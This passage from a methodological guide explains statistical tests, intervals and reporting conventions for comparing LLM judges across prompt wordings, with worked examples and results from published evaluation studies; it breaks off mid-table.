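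*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares training methods in this way, using the same resampled examples for every method and averaging over seeds. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had only 20 items but 84 answers to each, and kept each item's answers together in every draw. The bootstrap can be unreliable when outcomes are rare. In the 2026 paper, one effect on harmful answers had a p-value of 0.025 by the standard formula but 0.18 by the bootstrap, because in a few draws the harmful answers hardly varied and the standard errors became unstable. F1 can have the same problem when a test set has few positive items.

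Here is an invented comparison of two judges' F1 scores.

| Prompt | Judge A | Judge B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | +10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | +8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | +7 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | +5 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | +4 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.69 | +3 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.66 | −5 |
| Mean | 0.705 | 0.665 | +4.0 |

Judge A is four points better on average, but a team that used only prompt 8 would have picked judge B. The rankings of real judges in *PRIMEAPE* also changed with the prompt. The table shows that A is much more sensitive to wording than B, which can't be seen from the mean difference.

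### The tested prompts or all acceptable wordings

Suppose the bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.5 points. If the claim is only about these eight prompts, the prompts are fixed and the choice of items is the main source of error. The 95% interval is then 4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or 1.1 to 6.9 points.

If the claim is about acceptable wordings in general, the eight prompts are a sample, and another eight would have given a different mean. The differences in the table have a variance of 22.9. Dividing by eight prompts gives 2.9, and adding the item variance of 1.5² gives 5.1, so the standard error is 2.3. With so few prompts, 1.96 is too small a multiplier for the standard error. The t distribution with seven degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of prompts) gives 2.36, which is slightly larger than necessary because some of the error comes from the items. The interval is now −1.3 to 9.3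 points.

| Prompts treated as | 95% interval | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.1 to 6.9 | A has a higher F1 than B on items like these, averaged over these eight prompts |
| A sample | −1.3 to 9.3 | A did better on average, but the data don't establish that it would do so over other acceptable wordings |

Each interval is correct for its own claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats prompts as a sample and judges as fixed, on the grounds that evaluators choose judges deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of models. For a claim about only a fixed panel of prompts and judges, its wider intervals contain the true value 99–100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary.

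It is a mistake to use the narrow interval to support the broad claim. Psychologists call a similar error the fixed-effect fallacy, which means treating a sample of test materials as if no others existed. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to studies that take one generated answer as representative of a prompt.

A team that will use one frozen prompt should look at the difference under that prompt, not the mean across prompts. A team publishing a general comparison of two judges should treat the prompts as a sample, and its claim covers only wordings like those its prompt writers might have produced. With three prompts the multiplier would be 4.3, so a general claim would need a difference that is very large or very consistent across prompts.

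### McNemar's test for two prompts

McNemar's test suits the simpler question of whether one judge is more accurate under prompt A or prompt B on the same items. It uses only the items that the judge gets right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If the two prompts are equally accurate, each of these items is as likely to favour A as B.

Suppose that, of 200 items, the judge gets 152 right under both prompts, 26 wrong under both, 16 right only under A and 6 right only under B. Its accuracy is 84% under A and 79% under B. The test statistic is

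z = (16 − 6) / √(16 + 6) = 2.13,

which gives a p-value of 0.033. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.053, on the other side of the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed (here 0.018) from the exact p-value. The result is 0.035. They calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs in which there was no true difference. The mid-p test never gave false positives more than 5% of the time, and the formula above reached 5.4% at most. The exact test rarely went much above 3%, so it misses real differences that the others would find.

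The test can't show how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in an average score. Repeats can't be counted as extra items, because they are not independent.

It also doesn't measure F1, because it counts a missed violation and a false alarm as the same kind of error. Suppose 40 of the 200 items are violations, and the 22 items that differ are 16 false alarms and 6 caught violations that occur only under B.

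| Prompt | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 30 | 158 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| B | 16 | 18 | 24 | 142 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

A is significantly more accurate by McNemar's test, but B has the higher F1. The evaluator can compare recall by running the test on only the 40 violations. A and B disagree on six of these, and B is correct on all six, which gives a mid-p value of 0.016.

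### Tests for precision and F1

Precision can't be tested the same way, because the judge flags 12 items under A and 34 under B, so the two scores have different denominators. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) recommends a randomization test for precision and F1. If two judges are interchangeable, swapping their verdicts on an item should make no difference. The evaluator tosses a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the verdicts, then recalculates the difference in F1 over all items. After thousands of rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the observed one. With several prompts and repeats, the evaluator must swap all of an item's verdicts together. The test treats the prompts as fixed, so its result applies only to the prompts used.

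Yeh also shows that a test that ignores the pairing can fail to detect a difference. Two methods of finding grammatical relations in text had precisions of 49% and 64%. A chi-squared test, which assumed that the methods' results were independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while the randomization test gave less than 0.04. The methods tended to succeed on the same cases, and a test that ignores this overstates the error in their difference.

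*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) offers tests and sample-size calculations for F1, but its comparison also assumes that the two classifiers' predictions are independent, even when both use the same dataset. Two judges reading the same texts will usually find the same ones difficult, so the paired bootstrap or the randomization test is the better choice.

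### Small test sets

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when there are few items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many intervals and significance tests on sets of 15 to 100 items and built the best of them into the Python package evalstats. The table shows how often 95% intervals for the difference between two paired pass rates contained the true difference. The simulated data include deliberately lopsided cases, and the real data come from models' benchmark results.

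| Interval | Data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | Simulated | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | Real | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Bonett–Price | Simulated | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Bonett–Price | Real | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. On the real data, though, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% from about 50 items, so the advice matters most for very small sets and for sets where nearly all the disagreements go in the same direction.

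The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of items, then applies the usual formula for a paired difference. In the McNemar example, the counts become 17, 7 and 202, and the interval for the five-point difference in accuracy is 0.2 to 9.7 points. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. To test a paired difference, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test for yes/no results and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for ratings.

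Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets into categories with the open-weight model Gemma 3 1B. The model was not acting as a judge, but choosing a judge prompt poses the same problem. Arawjo ran every prompt on 120 labelled tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of them to simulate a small evaluation. In 43% of draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was not the best on all 120. The eight prompts form 28 pairs, and even with a correction for 28 comparisons, at least one pair's bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With corrected Bonett–Price intervals, that happened in 0.6% of draws.

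With 20 tickets, the intervals were reliable but ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% when Arawjo used 80 tickets.

evalstats doesn't yet cover F1. An evaluator who needs F1 still has to use the bootstrap or a randomization test, and should have well over 100 items with plenty of positives among them.

### Comparing more than two judges or prompts

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of tests. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19% of simulations.

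The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with six tests a p-value must be below 0.0083. In the simulations it cut the rate to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the three smallest p-values were 0.004, 0.009 and 0.020, only the first would be significant under Bonferroni, but the first two would be under Holm. For small test sets, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals and either Shaffer's or the Romano–Wolf method for p-values, since both of these can detect more differences than Holm's when comparisons share items.

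Mandujano Reyes also compared six open-weight models on 1,497 items from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the models answered questions instead of judging answers. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did with either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. Under a different but equally defensible statistical model of the same data, only two of these three differences remained significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033. A ranking that depends on such a result is best reported as unresolved.

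Comparing two judges under eight prompts doesn't require a correction for multiple comparisons if the evaluator plans a single test of the mean difference and reports the eight separate differences only as description. Testing each prompt and then reporting the ones where judge A wins does require one. A gap that is significant under some prompts and not others doesn't show that the gap depends on wording. A gap of seven points might pass the threshold and a gap of five just miss it, with no reliable difference between the two gaps. Testing whether wording changes the gap requires an interval for the difference between the gaps.

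### No detected difference and a small difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two judges are equally good. The interval of −1.3 to 9.3 points in the first example includes both zero and a gap of nine points. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), which compares ways of shortening prompts, found 47 of 56 comparisons inconclusive and correctly states that this does not establish equivalence. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) tested 18 models as graders and found no significant difference for seven of the 153 pairs. It concludes that the models in each of those pairs perform similarly, which may well be true, but the p-values alone can't show it.

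To show that a difference is small, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the limit is three points, the evaluator can call the judges equivalent at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each limit. An interval of 0.5 to 2.1 would show both that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter.

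Showing that two judges are equivalent within a limit takes about as much data as detecting a difference the size of that limit. The limit must be about 2.9 standard errors for equivalence, compared with 2.8 for the minimum detectable effect. An 80% chance of showing equivalence when the judges are equal therefore requires a standard error of about a third of the limit, or one point here. In the first example, the standard error from items alone was 1.5 points, which is already above that. Showing equivalence over other acceptable wordings requires the wider interval that treats prompts as a sample.

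### Twelve prompts for a safety benchmark

The same methods apply when a judge compares other systems. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much judge prompts affect results on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful content. Six systems answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary judge, labelled every answer as harmful or not with each of 12 prompts at temperature zero.

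Six of the prompts told the judge to check an answer claim by claim, and six told it to judge the answer as a whole. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert role, making four combinations with three wordings each. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful. The last column gives the largest difference in that share between wordings of the same combination.

| System | Lowest | Highest | Swing in points | Swing from surface rewording |
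|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The 95% interval for DeepSeek's swing is 20.4 to 28.7 points, or 16.4 to 24.0 for rewording alone. Zhang ran each prompt once, so the swings include some chance variation, but chance is unlikely to explain 20 points at temperature zero. The third wording gave the highest rates for five of the six systems in every combination. In the versions with a role, this wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist". Zhang regards the wordings as equivalent but reports no independent check. Much of the variation came from the 100 copyright requests, where the rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most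 5.4 in any other category. The prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, and it isn't obvious how that applies to copied or paraphrased text.

The models' ranking changed less across prompts than their harmful rates did. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, ahead of GLM-5 by 5 to 15 points. GLM-5's rate was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's under nine prompts, lower under two and the same under one. Taking the difference within each prompt shows a pattern that isn't visible from each model's range alone. GLM-5's rate was higher by an average of 3.8 points under the claim-by-claim prompts, but the two were almost equal under the others. Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate than Claude under every prompt but one.

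Zhang reports reversals for two more pairs, GPT-4.1 with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 with MiniMax M2, in 56% and 52% of bootstrap samples. In the published rates, neither pair changes order between prompts, although each ties under one prompt. A bootstrap sample counts as a reversal if the pair's order differs between any two of the 12 prompts, so a near-tie under one prompt can produce a high percentage. These percentages show that the order is uncertain under at least one prompt, not that changing the wording reverses it.

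Without gold labels, the study can't show which prompt is right. The prompts that gave high rates may have caught harmful answers that the others missed, or flagged harmless ones. The study also can't show how sensitive open-weight judges are to prompt wording. A second part used the open-weight MiniMax M2 and GLM-5 as judges alongside Claude, but gave each judge different prompts. GLM-5 seems to have been more lenient than Claude, even though it judged 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax and 7.9% for Claude. GLM-5 had received all the prompts with the third wording, and Claude's average rate under those prompts in the main experiment was about 17%.

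Human labels for a random sample of answers can correct a comparison of systems for the judge's errors. Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score over all answers and adds the average of human score minus judge score on the labelled ones. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in that difference. The correction is needed even when the judge agrees well with humans. In one demonstration, six open-weight and proprietary judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their combined scores agreed well with the human ones (weighted kappa 0.66). The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human labels per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system compared, none of them from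 items used to write or tune the judge prompt.

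## Computing and reporting an average over prompts

Evaluators who score a judge under several prompts usually want to summarise the results in one number. But "average F1" can mean at least three numbers, and the figure after a ± sign can also mean several things. A report therefore has to give the formula for the average and explain what the ± figure measures.

### Three ways to average F1

This example reuses the invented prompts A, B and C from "How much wording moves precision, recall and F1". The judge labels the same 1,000 items under each prompt, and 200 of them are violations. It is most lenient under B and strictest under C. The F1 scores are 0.727 for A, 0.706 for B and 0.600 for C.

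| Method | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the F1 scores | 0.727, 0.706, 0.600 | 0.678 |
| F1 of mean precision and mean recall | Precision 0.658, recall 0.767 | 0.708 |
| F1 of pooled counts | 460 TP, 320 FP, 140 FN | 0.667 |

The mean of the F1 scores is the score an evaluator would get on average by picking one of the three prompts at random and using it for every item. It suits most comparisons of judges because most evaluators run only one prompt.

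Pooling adds up the counts from all the prompts before calculating F1. The result is roughly what an evaluator would get by drawing a new prompt at random for each item. Stricter prompts get more weight, because a prompt's weight is proportional to the number of items flagged under it plus its true positives and false negatives. Here C gets 43% of the weight and B gets 25%, which pulls the pooled figure below the mean. Pooling is the better choice if the evaluator rotated the prompts so that each one covered only some of the items, since each prompt may then have too few items for a usable F1 of its own.

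The F1 of mean precision and mean recall combines B's high precision with C's high recall, although no single run had both. It is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores and can be far higher. Suppose the judge flags only 20 items under one prompt, all of them violations, and flags all 1,000 items under another. The F1 scores are 0.18 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.26. But mean precision is 0.60 and mean recall is 0.55, which gives an F1 of 0.57 and would make two nearly useless prompts look mediocre.

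Precision has a similar ambiguity. Its mean over the prompts is 0.658, but computing it from the pooled counts gives 0.590. Recall and accuracy don't have this problem when every prompt covers the same items, because their denominators don't change.

Machine learning researchers met the same problem in cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts called folds and scores each part in turn. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), found that papers and software packages calculated F1 over folds in incompatible ways, and that the literature did not discuss the details. Raschka, in *How can the F1-score help with dealing with class imbalance?*, introduces their work with three ways to compute the score. Advice about folds doesn't carry over directly to prompts, because each fold contains different items. Pooling the folds therefore counts every item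 once, while pooling three prompts counts every item three times.

Macro-F1 adds a second average, over classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call the two common formulas "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". With averaged F1, the result is the same whether the evaluator averages over classes or prompts first. *FairJudge* (2026), which trains open-weight judges to choose between A, B and a tie, says in one sentence that it averages the F1 scores of the three classes and doesn't derive F1 from the aggregated precision and recall. Without that sentence, a reader who recalculated F1 from the published precision and recall could think the table was wrong.

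### A majority vote is a different judge

An evaluator can also combine the verdicts from the three prompts before scoring, by taking the majority verdict on each item. This creates a new judge that needs three calls per item. The counts for A, B and C aren't enough to calculate the new judge's F1, because they don't show whether the three prompts produced errors on the same items.

| How the errors overlap | TP | FP | FN | F1 of the vote |
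|---|---|---|---|---|
| As unfavourably as possible | 140 | 100 | 60 | 0.64 |
| A stricter prompt flags the same items as a more lenient one, plus others | 160 | 80 | 40 | 0.73 |
| Errors are independent | 175 | 28 | 25 | 0.87 |
| No two prompts lead to an error on the same item | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

All four rows are compatible with the same three sets of counts. In the second row, the prompts differ only in strictness, so the vote always agrees with the middle prompt, A. A single judge given several paraphrases of a prompt is probably closer to this row than to the third, because its errors across the paraphrases are likely to come from the same misunderstandings.

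Some evidence comes from votes over judges instead of prompts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues took the majority verdict of the five best judges, two open-weight and three proprietary. The vote had an average macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the best single judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, at 49.4. On comparisons that one of the five judges got wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. If different models share this many errors, one model may repeat even more of its errors across different prompt wordings.

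A team that plans to use the vote should report the vote's score, computed from the saved item-level verdicts. If the number of prompts is even, the team also has to set a rule for ties in advance. It can't claim the vote's score if it plans to use only one prompt, even one included in the vote.

### Standard deviation, interval, range or best prompt

These are the common ways to report the scores of A, B and C:

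| Convention | F1 | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 0.727, 0.706, 0.600 | The result under each wording |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.678 (0.068) | How far a single prompt's score typically is from the mean |
| Mean and 95% interval | 0.678 ± 0.17 | Where the mean over all acceptable prompts might lie |
| Range | 0.600 to 0.727 | The extremes among these three prompts |
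| Worst prompt | 0.600 | How bad the result was under an acceptable wording |
| Best prompt | 0.727 | How well the judge might do after tuning, if new items confirm it |

The standard deviation, 0.068, measures how much scores vary between prompts, while the confidence interval measures uncertainty in their mean. Dividing 0.068 by √3 gives a standard error of 0.039. With only three prompts, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 4.30 for a 95% interval, which therefore extends 0.17 on either side of the mean, from 0.51 to 0.85. The same three scores could be reported as "0.68 ± 0.07" (standard deviation), "0.68 ± 0.04" (standard error) or "0.68 ± 0.17" (95% interval), so reports should label every ± value.

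This interval also leaves out most of the error from the choice of items. All three prompts use the same 1,000 items, so an unusually easy sample would raise all three scores without making them differ more. The section "Deciding whether two judges or systems differ" explains how to add the item error and when an interval from the items alone is enough.

The range of scores tends to grow with the number of prompts the evaluator tries. If prompt scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 5 points with three prompts, 9 with ten and 15 with 100. A judge with a range of 9 points over ten prompts may therefore be no more sensitive to wording than one with a range of 5 over three. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it is the better measure for comparing studies.

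The worst score across prompts is useful when other people will write their own prompts and a bad result would have serious consequences. However, the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, because it partly reflects bad luck. Rerunning that prompt can show whether the judge handles it badly or scored low by chance, and testing it on new items can show whether the result holds elsewhere.

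With up to about ten prompts, there is little reason not to show every score. Readers can't tell from a mean and standard deviation whether all the prompts differ a little or one of them makes the judge fail. With more prompts, the full list of scores can go in an appendix or data file, and the main text can give the mean, standard deviation and a few quantiles.

### Why the best prompt looks too good

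The highest score among several prompts is, on average, higher than that prompt's true score, because the evaluator picked the prompt partly for its luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true F1 of 0.70, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten will average about 0.73. With 100 prompts, it will average about 0.75.

Only errors that differ between prompts cause this bias, so an easy sample that raises every prompt's score equally doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. Some items suit one wording better than another by chance, and a judge that samples its output also varies by chance from run to run. Both sources of error shrink as the number of items grows, so the bias is largest for small test sets.

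The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. If the chosen prompt's score drops from 0.73 on the first set to 0.70 on the second, the report should give 0.70. Mikhailov and colleagues chose their main prompts on the evaluation pairs and acknowledge that using held-out data would have avoided favouring them.

When a team compares two judges using the best prompt found for each, it should try the same number of prompts for both. A team that tries 30 prompts for its own judge and one for a rival gives its judge two advantages, because some of the 30 prompts may be better and the highest score is also inflated by luck. Testing the chosen prompts on new items removes only the second advantage. The report should give the number of prompts tried for each judge, including any discarded early.

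### Where multi-prompt reporting came from

Two papers from 2024 shaped the current conventions. Both were mainly about models that answer questions, not judges.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models, 16 of them open-weight, on 39 tasks. For tasks from two of their three benchmarks, they had an average of 240 and 175 checked paraphrases of the instruction. They argued that the right summary depends on its purpose, and proposed three:

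- Average performance is the mean score over all paraphrases. They recommend it to developers who want to show how robust a new model is.
- Maximum performance is the score with the best paraphrase. It suits someone who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and they advise checking the chosen prompt on new items.
- The combined score is maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]. It suits someone choosing a model for a product in which users write their own prompts.

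The choice of metric can change a ranking. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place by maximum performance, with 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's combined score would be 0.74 × (1 − (0.74 − 0.17)), or 0.32, compared with 0.69 for prompts A, B and C. This formula uses the maximum twice, so luck in the choice of prompt affects it too.

To save money on a smaller test of four proprietary OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each item and repeated this 20 times. For accuracy, this estimates the same quantity as running every paraphrase on every item. For F1, it would estimate the pooled F1, not the mean of the paraphrases' F1 scores. They searched for the best paraphrase in stages, scoring all of them on ten items, the top 100 on another ten, and the top ten on the remaining items. They used those remaining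 items both to pick the best of the final ten paraphrases and to score it, so its score was still biased somewhat upward.

They also found that the rankings of models by average performance were almost identical with and without faulty paraphrases, which made up about 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 16% for another. An evaluator of judges shouldn't rely on this, because a few bad prompts can shift every score without changing the ranking, and a judge prompt with a changed criterion can favour a judge that follows instructions less closely.

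*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting the whole distribution of scores over prompts. The median describes a typical prompt, the 95th percentile what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th what an inexperienced user might get. Unlike the minimum and maximum, these percentiles don't keep moving outwards as the number of prompts grows.

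Running 100 prompts on every item is expensive, so they estimate the distribution from a small share of the calls:

1. Run a subset of the combinations of prompt and item, balanced so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often.
2. Fit a logistic regression in which each prompt has a quality and each item has a difficulty. The probability of a correct answer depends on quality minus difficulty. The model can also use features of the prompt's text.
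3. Predict the results for the missing combinations, and average the observed and predicted results for each prompt.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the percentiles.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this method accurately estimated the percentiles for 100 prompts using only as many model calls as it takes to run two prompts in full. Estimating the median took fewer calls than estimating the extremes.

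The simple version fits a judge's verdicts less well because it assumes that a better prompt is better for every item, whereas a stricter prompt makes a judge more accurate on violations and less accurate on harmless items. An evaluator could avoid this problem by fitting the model separately to the two classes. That would give estimates of recall and specificity for each prompt, which the evaluator could use to compute precision and F1.

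Maia Polo and colleagues also tried their method on a judge, the proprietary GPT-4o-mini. They gave it 100 prompts for comparing four models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and used about 1,600 of the 80,500 possible calls. Some prompts consistently produced higher scores for all four models, but the ranking of the models changed under 36% of the prompts. The four models had similar abilities, which makes such changes more likely. The scores were win rates, and there were no human labels for checking which prompts gave better verdicts.

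### What recent papers report

Reporting still varies widely. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* notes that judge design has no standards and that researchers typically choose the prompt, scale and model by intuition. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 follow good reporting practices, though each also has a gap.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists its 17 open-weight judges and prints the prompt they all received, which asks for a rating from 1 to 5 for one quality of a news summary. It describes the decoding as deterministic. The parser takes the first whole number from 1 to 5, and if there is none, the judge gets one more attempt with a longer output limit. For models that don't accept a separate system instruction, the role description went at the start of the user's message, so the layout differed slightly between judges. Because all the judges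 received the same wording, the scores can't show how much a different wording would matter. The parser could also misread a score, since an answer that began "On a scale of 1 to 5" would count as a 1.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a crossed design in which five open-weight judges assess every item under six conditions, giving 30 verdicts per item. It names exact model versions, such as qwen3-30b-a3b-instruct-2507, prints full prompts, sets the temperature to zero and limits the answer to one token, A or B. But the conditions aren't all paraphrases, since one swaps the order of the responses and another has a strict rubric under which any material error is a reason to reject a response. An average over all six would mix the effects of wording, order and a changed criterion, so a study with this design should report these effects separately.

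*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested robustness with one alternative prompt, which left out the list of valid scores. About 30% of the scores changed by one point. With the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56 of 495 scores matched the human score under one prompt but not the other. The paper calls its method highly robust because the combined scores of its panel of judges barely changed. That may be fair for the panel, but the 30% figure is more relevant to someone using a single judge. The paper didn't repeat either prompt, so it isn't clear how much of that figure came from wording rather than from variation between runs.

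*PRIMEAPE* reports that, on average, only 76.9% of outputs followed the requested format exactly, but the parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the scores rely on a tolerant parser. Mikhailov and colleagues also list the lack of repeats as a limitation.

Kishore gives a reporting checklist for researchers who use language models as raters. Besides the usual settings, it covers how the researchers established that the prompts were equivalent, which sources of variation they treated as fixed and why, and all the variance components with intervals. Reporting these components would let other teams plan their own studies.

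### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Sometimes an evaluator needs to know how common something is rather than the judge's F1, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that contain a violation. The share the judge flags can be a poor estimate. For the same 1,000 items, the true rate is 20%, but the judge flags 24% under prompt A, 14% under B and 40% under C.

Lee and colleagues correct the raw rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

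corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Flagged items are either violations that the judge caught or harmless items that it flagged by mistake, so if the true rate is θ, the raw rate is θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives the correction formula. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of items with both human labels and the judge's verdicts.

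| Prompt | Raw rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected with its own calibration | Corrected with A's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.600 | 0.975 | 0.20 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 0.429 |

Each prompt gives the right answer, 0.20, when its raw rate is corrected with its own calibration. The match is exact only because the example calculates sensitivity and specificity from the same items as the raw rate. With a separate calibration set, the corrected rates would scatter around 0.20.

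Using A's calibration for the other prompts is worse than no correction. B's corrected rate falls to less than a third of the true value, and C's rises to more than twice the true value. Lee and colleagues assume the same judge and prompting strategy for the calibration set and the new items. An evaluator who changes the prompt can keep the human labels but has to rerun the judge on the calibration items with the new prompt.

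To correct an average over prompts, the evaluator can average the raw rates, sensitivities and specificities, then apply the formula once. Here the averages are 0.26, 0.767 and 0.867, which again give 0.20. This is safer than correcting each prompt separately and averaging the results, because one prompt with a very small denominator could give an extreme value. A majority vote across prompts needs its own calibration.

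#### How precise the corrected rate is

The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. With n new items, m₁ calibration items that are violations and m₀ that are harmless, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²,

where p is the raw rate, θ the corrected rate, s₀ the specificity and s₁ the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments to each estimate so that the interval works better with few items.

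Suppose the evaluator uses prompt A on 1,000 new items and has human labels for a random sample of 200 others, 40 of which are violations. The formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.20 ± 0.07. The raw rate alone would give a narrower interval, 0.24 ± 0.03, that excludes the true value. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, intervals from the raw rate almost never contained the true value except where the two kinds of error cancelled, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. With the proprietary GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on Chatbot Arena, the corrected 95% intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

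The evaluator in this example could also ignore the judge and count the violations among the 200 labelled items. That would give 0.20 ± 0.06, a slightly narrower interval, without any judge calls, so labelling the 1,000 items with prompt A has not improved the estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge does help. It has to be accurate, and the true rate should not be close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

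The correction is more useful when the share of violations differs between the labelled items and the new material. For example, a team may have built its calibration set to be half violations, or may use last year's labels for this year's traffic. A simple count of the labelled violations would then give the wrong rate for the new material. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo uses to compare systems, would also be biased, because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets. The formula above remains valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

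If the evaluator can choose which items to label, dividing the labels unevenly between violations and harmless items can narrow the interval. For prompt A, most of the uncertainty from calibration comes from specificity, because harmless items are four times as common as violations. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each class first, then using the estimated error rates to divide the remaining labels.

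### When calibration doesn't carry over

Sensitivity and specificity can also depend on the source of the texts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when an evaluator calibrates a judge once and uses the same calibration for two models. The central measure is Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any calibration error about 1.4 times if J is 0.7 and five times if J is 0.2.

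Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges were Mistral Large and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, and the table gives the results with Gemma 4 as judge. Each figure is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
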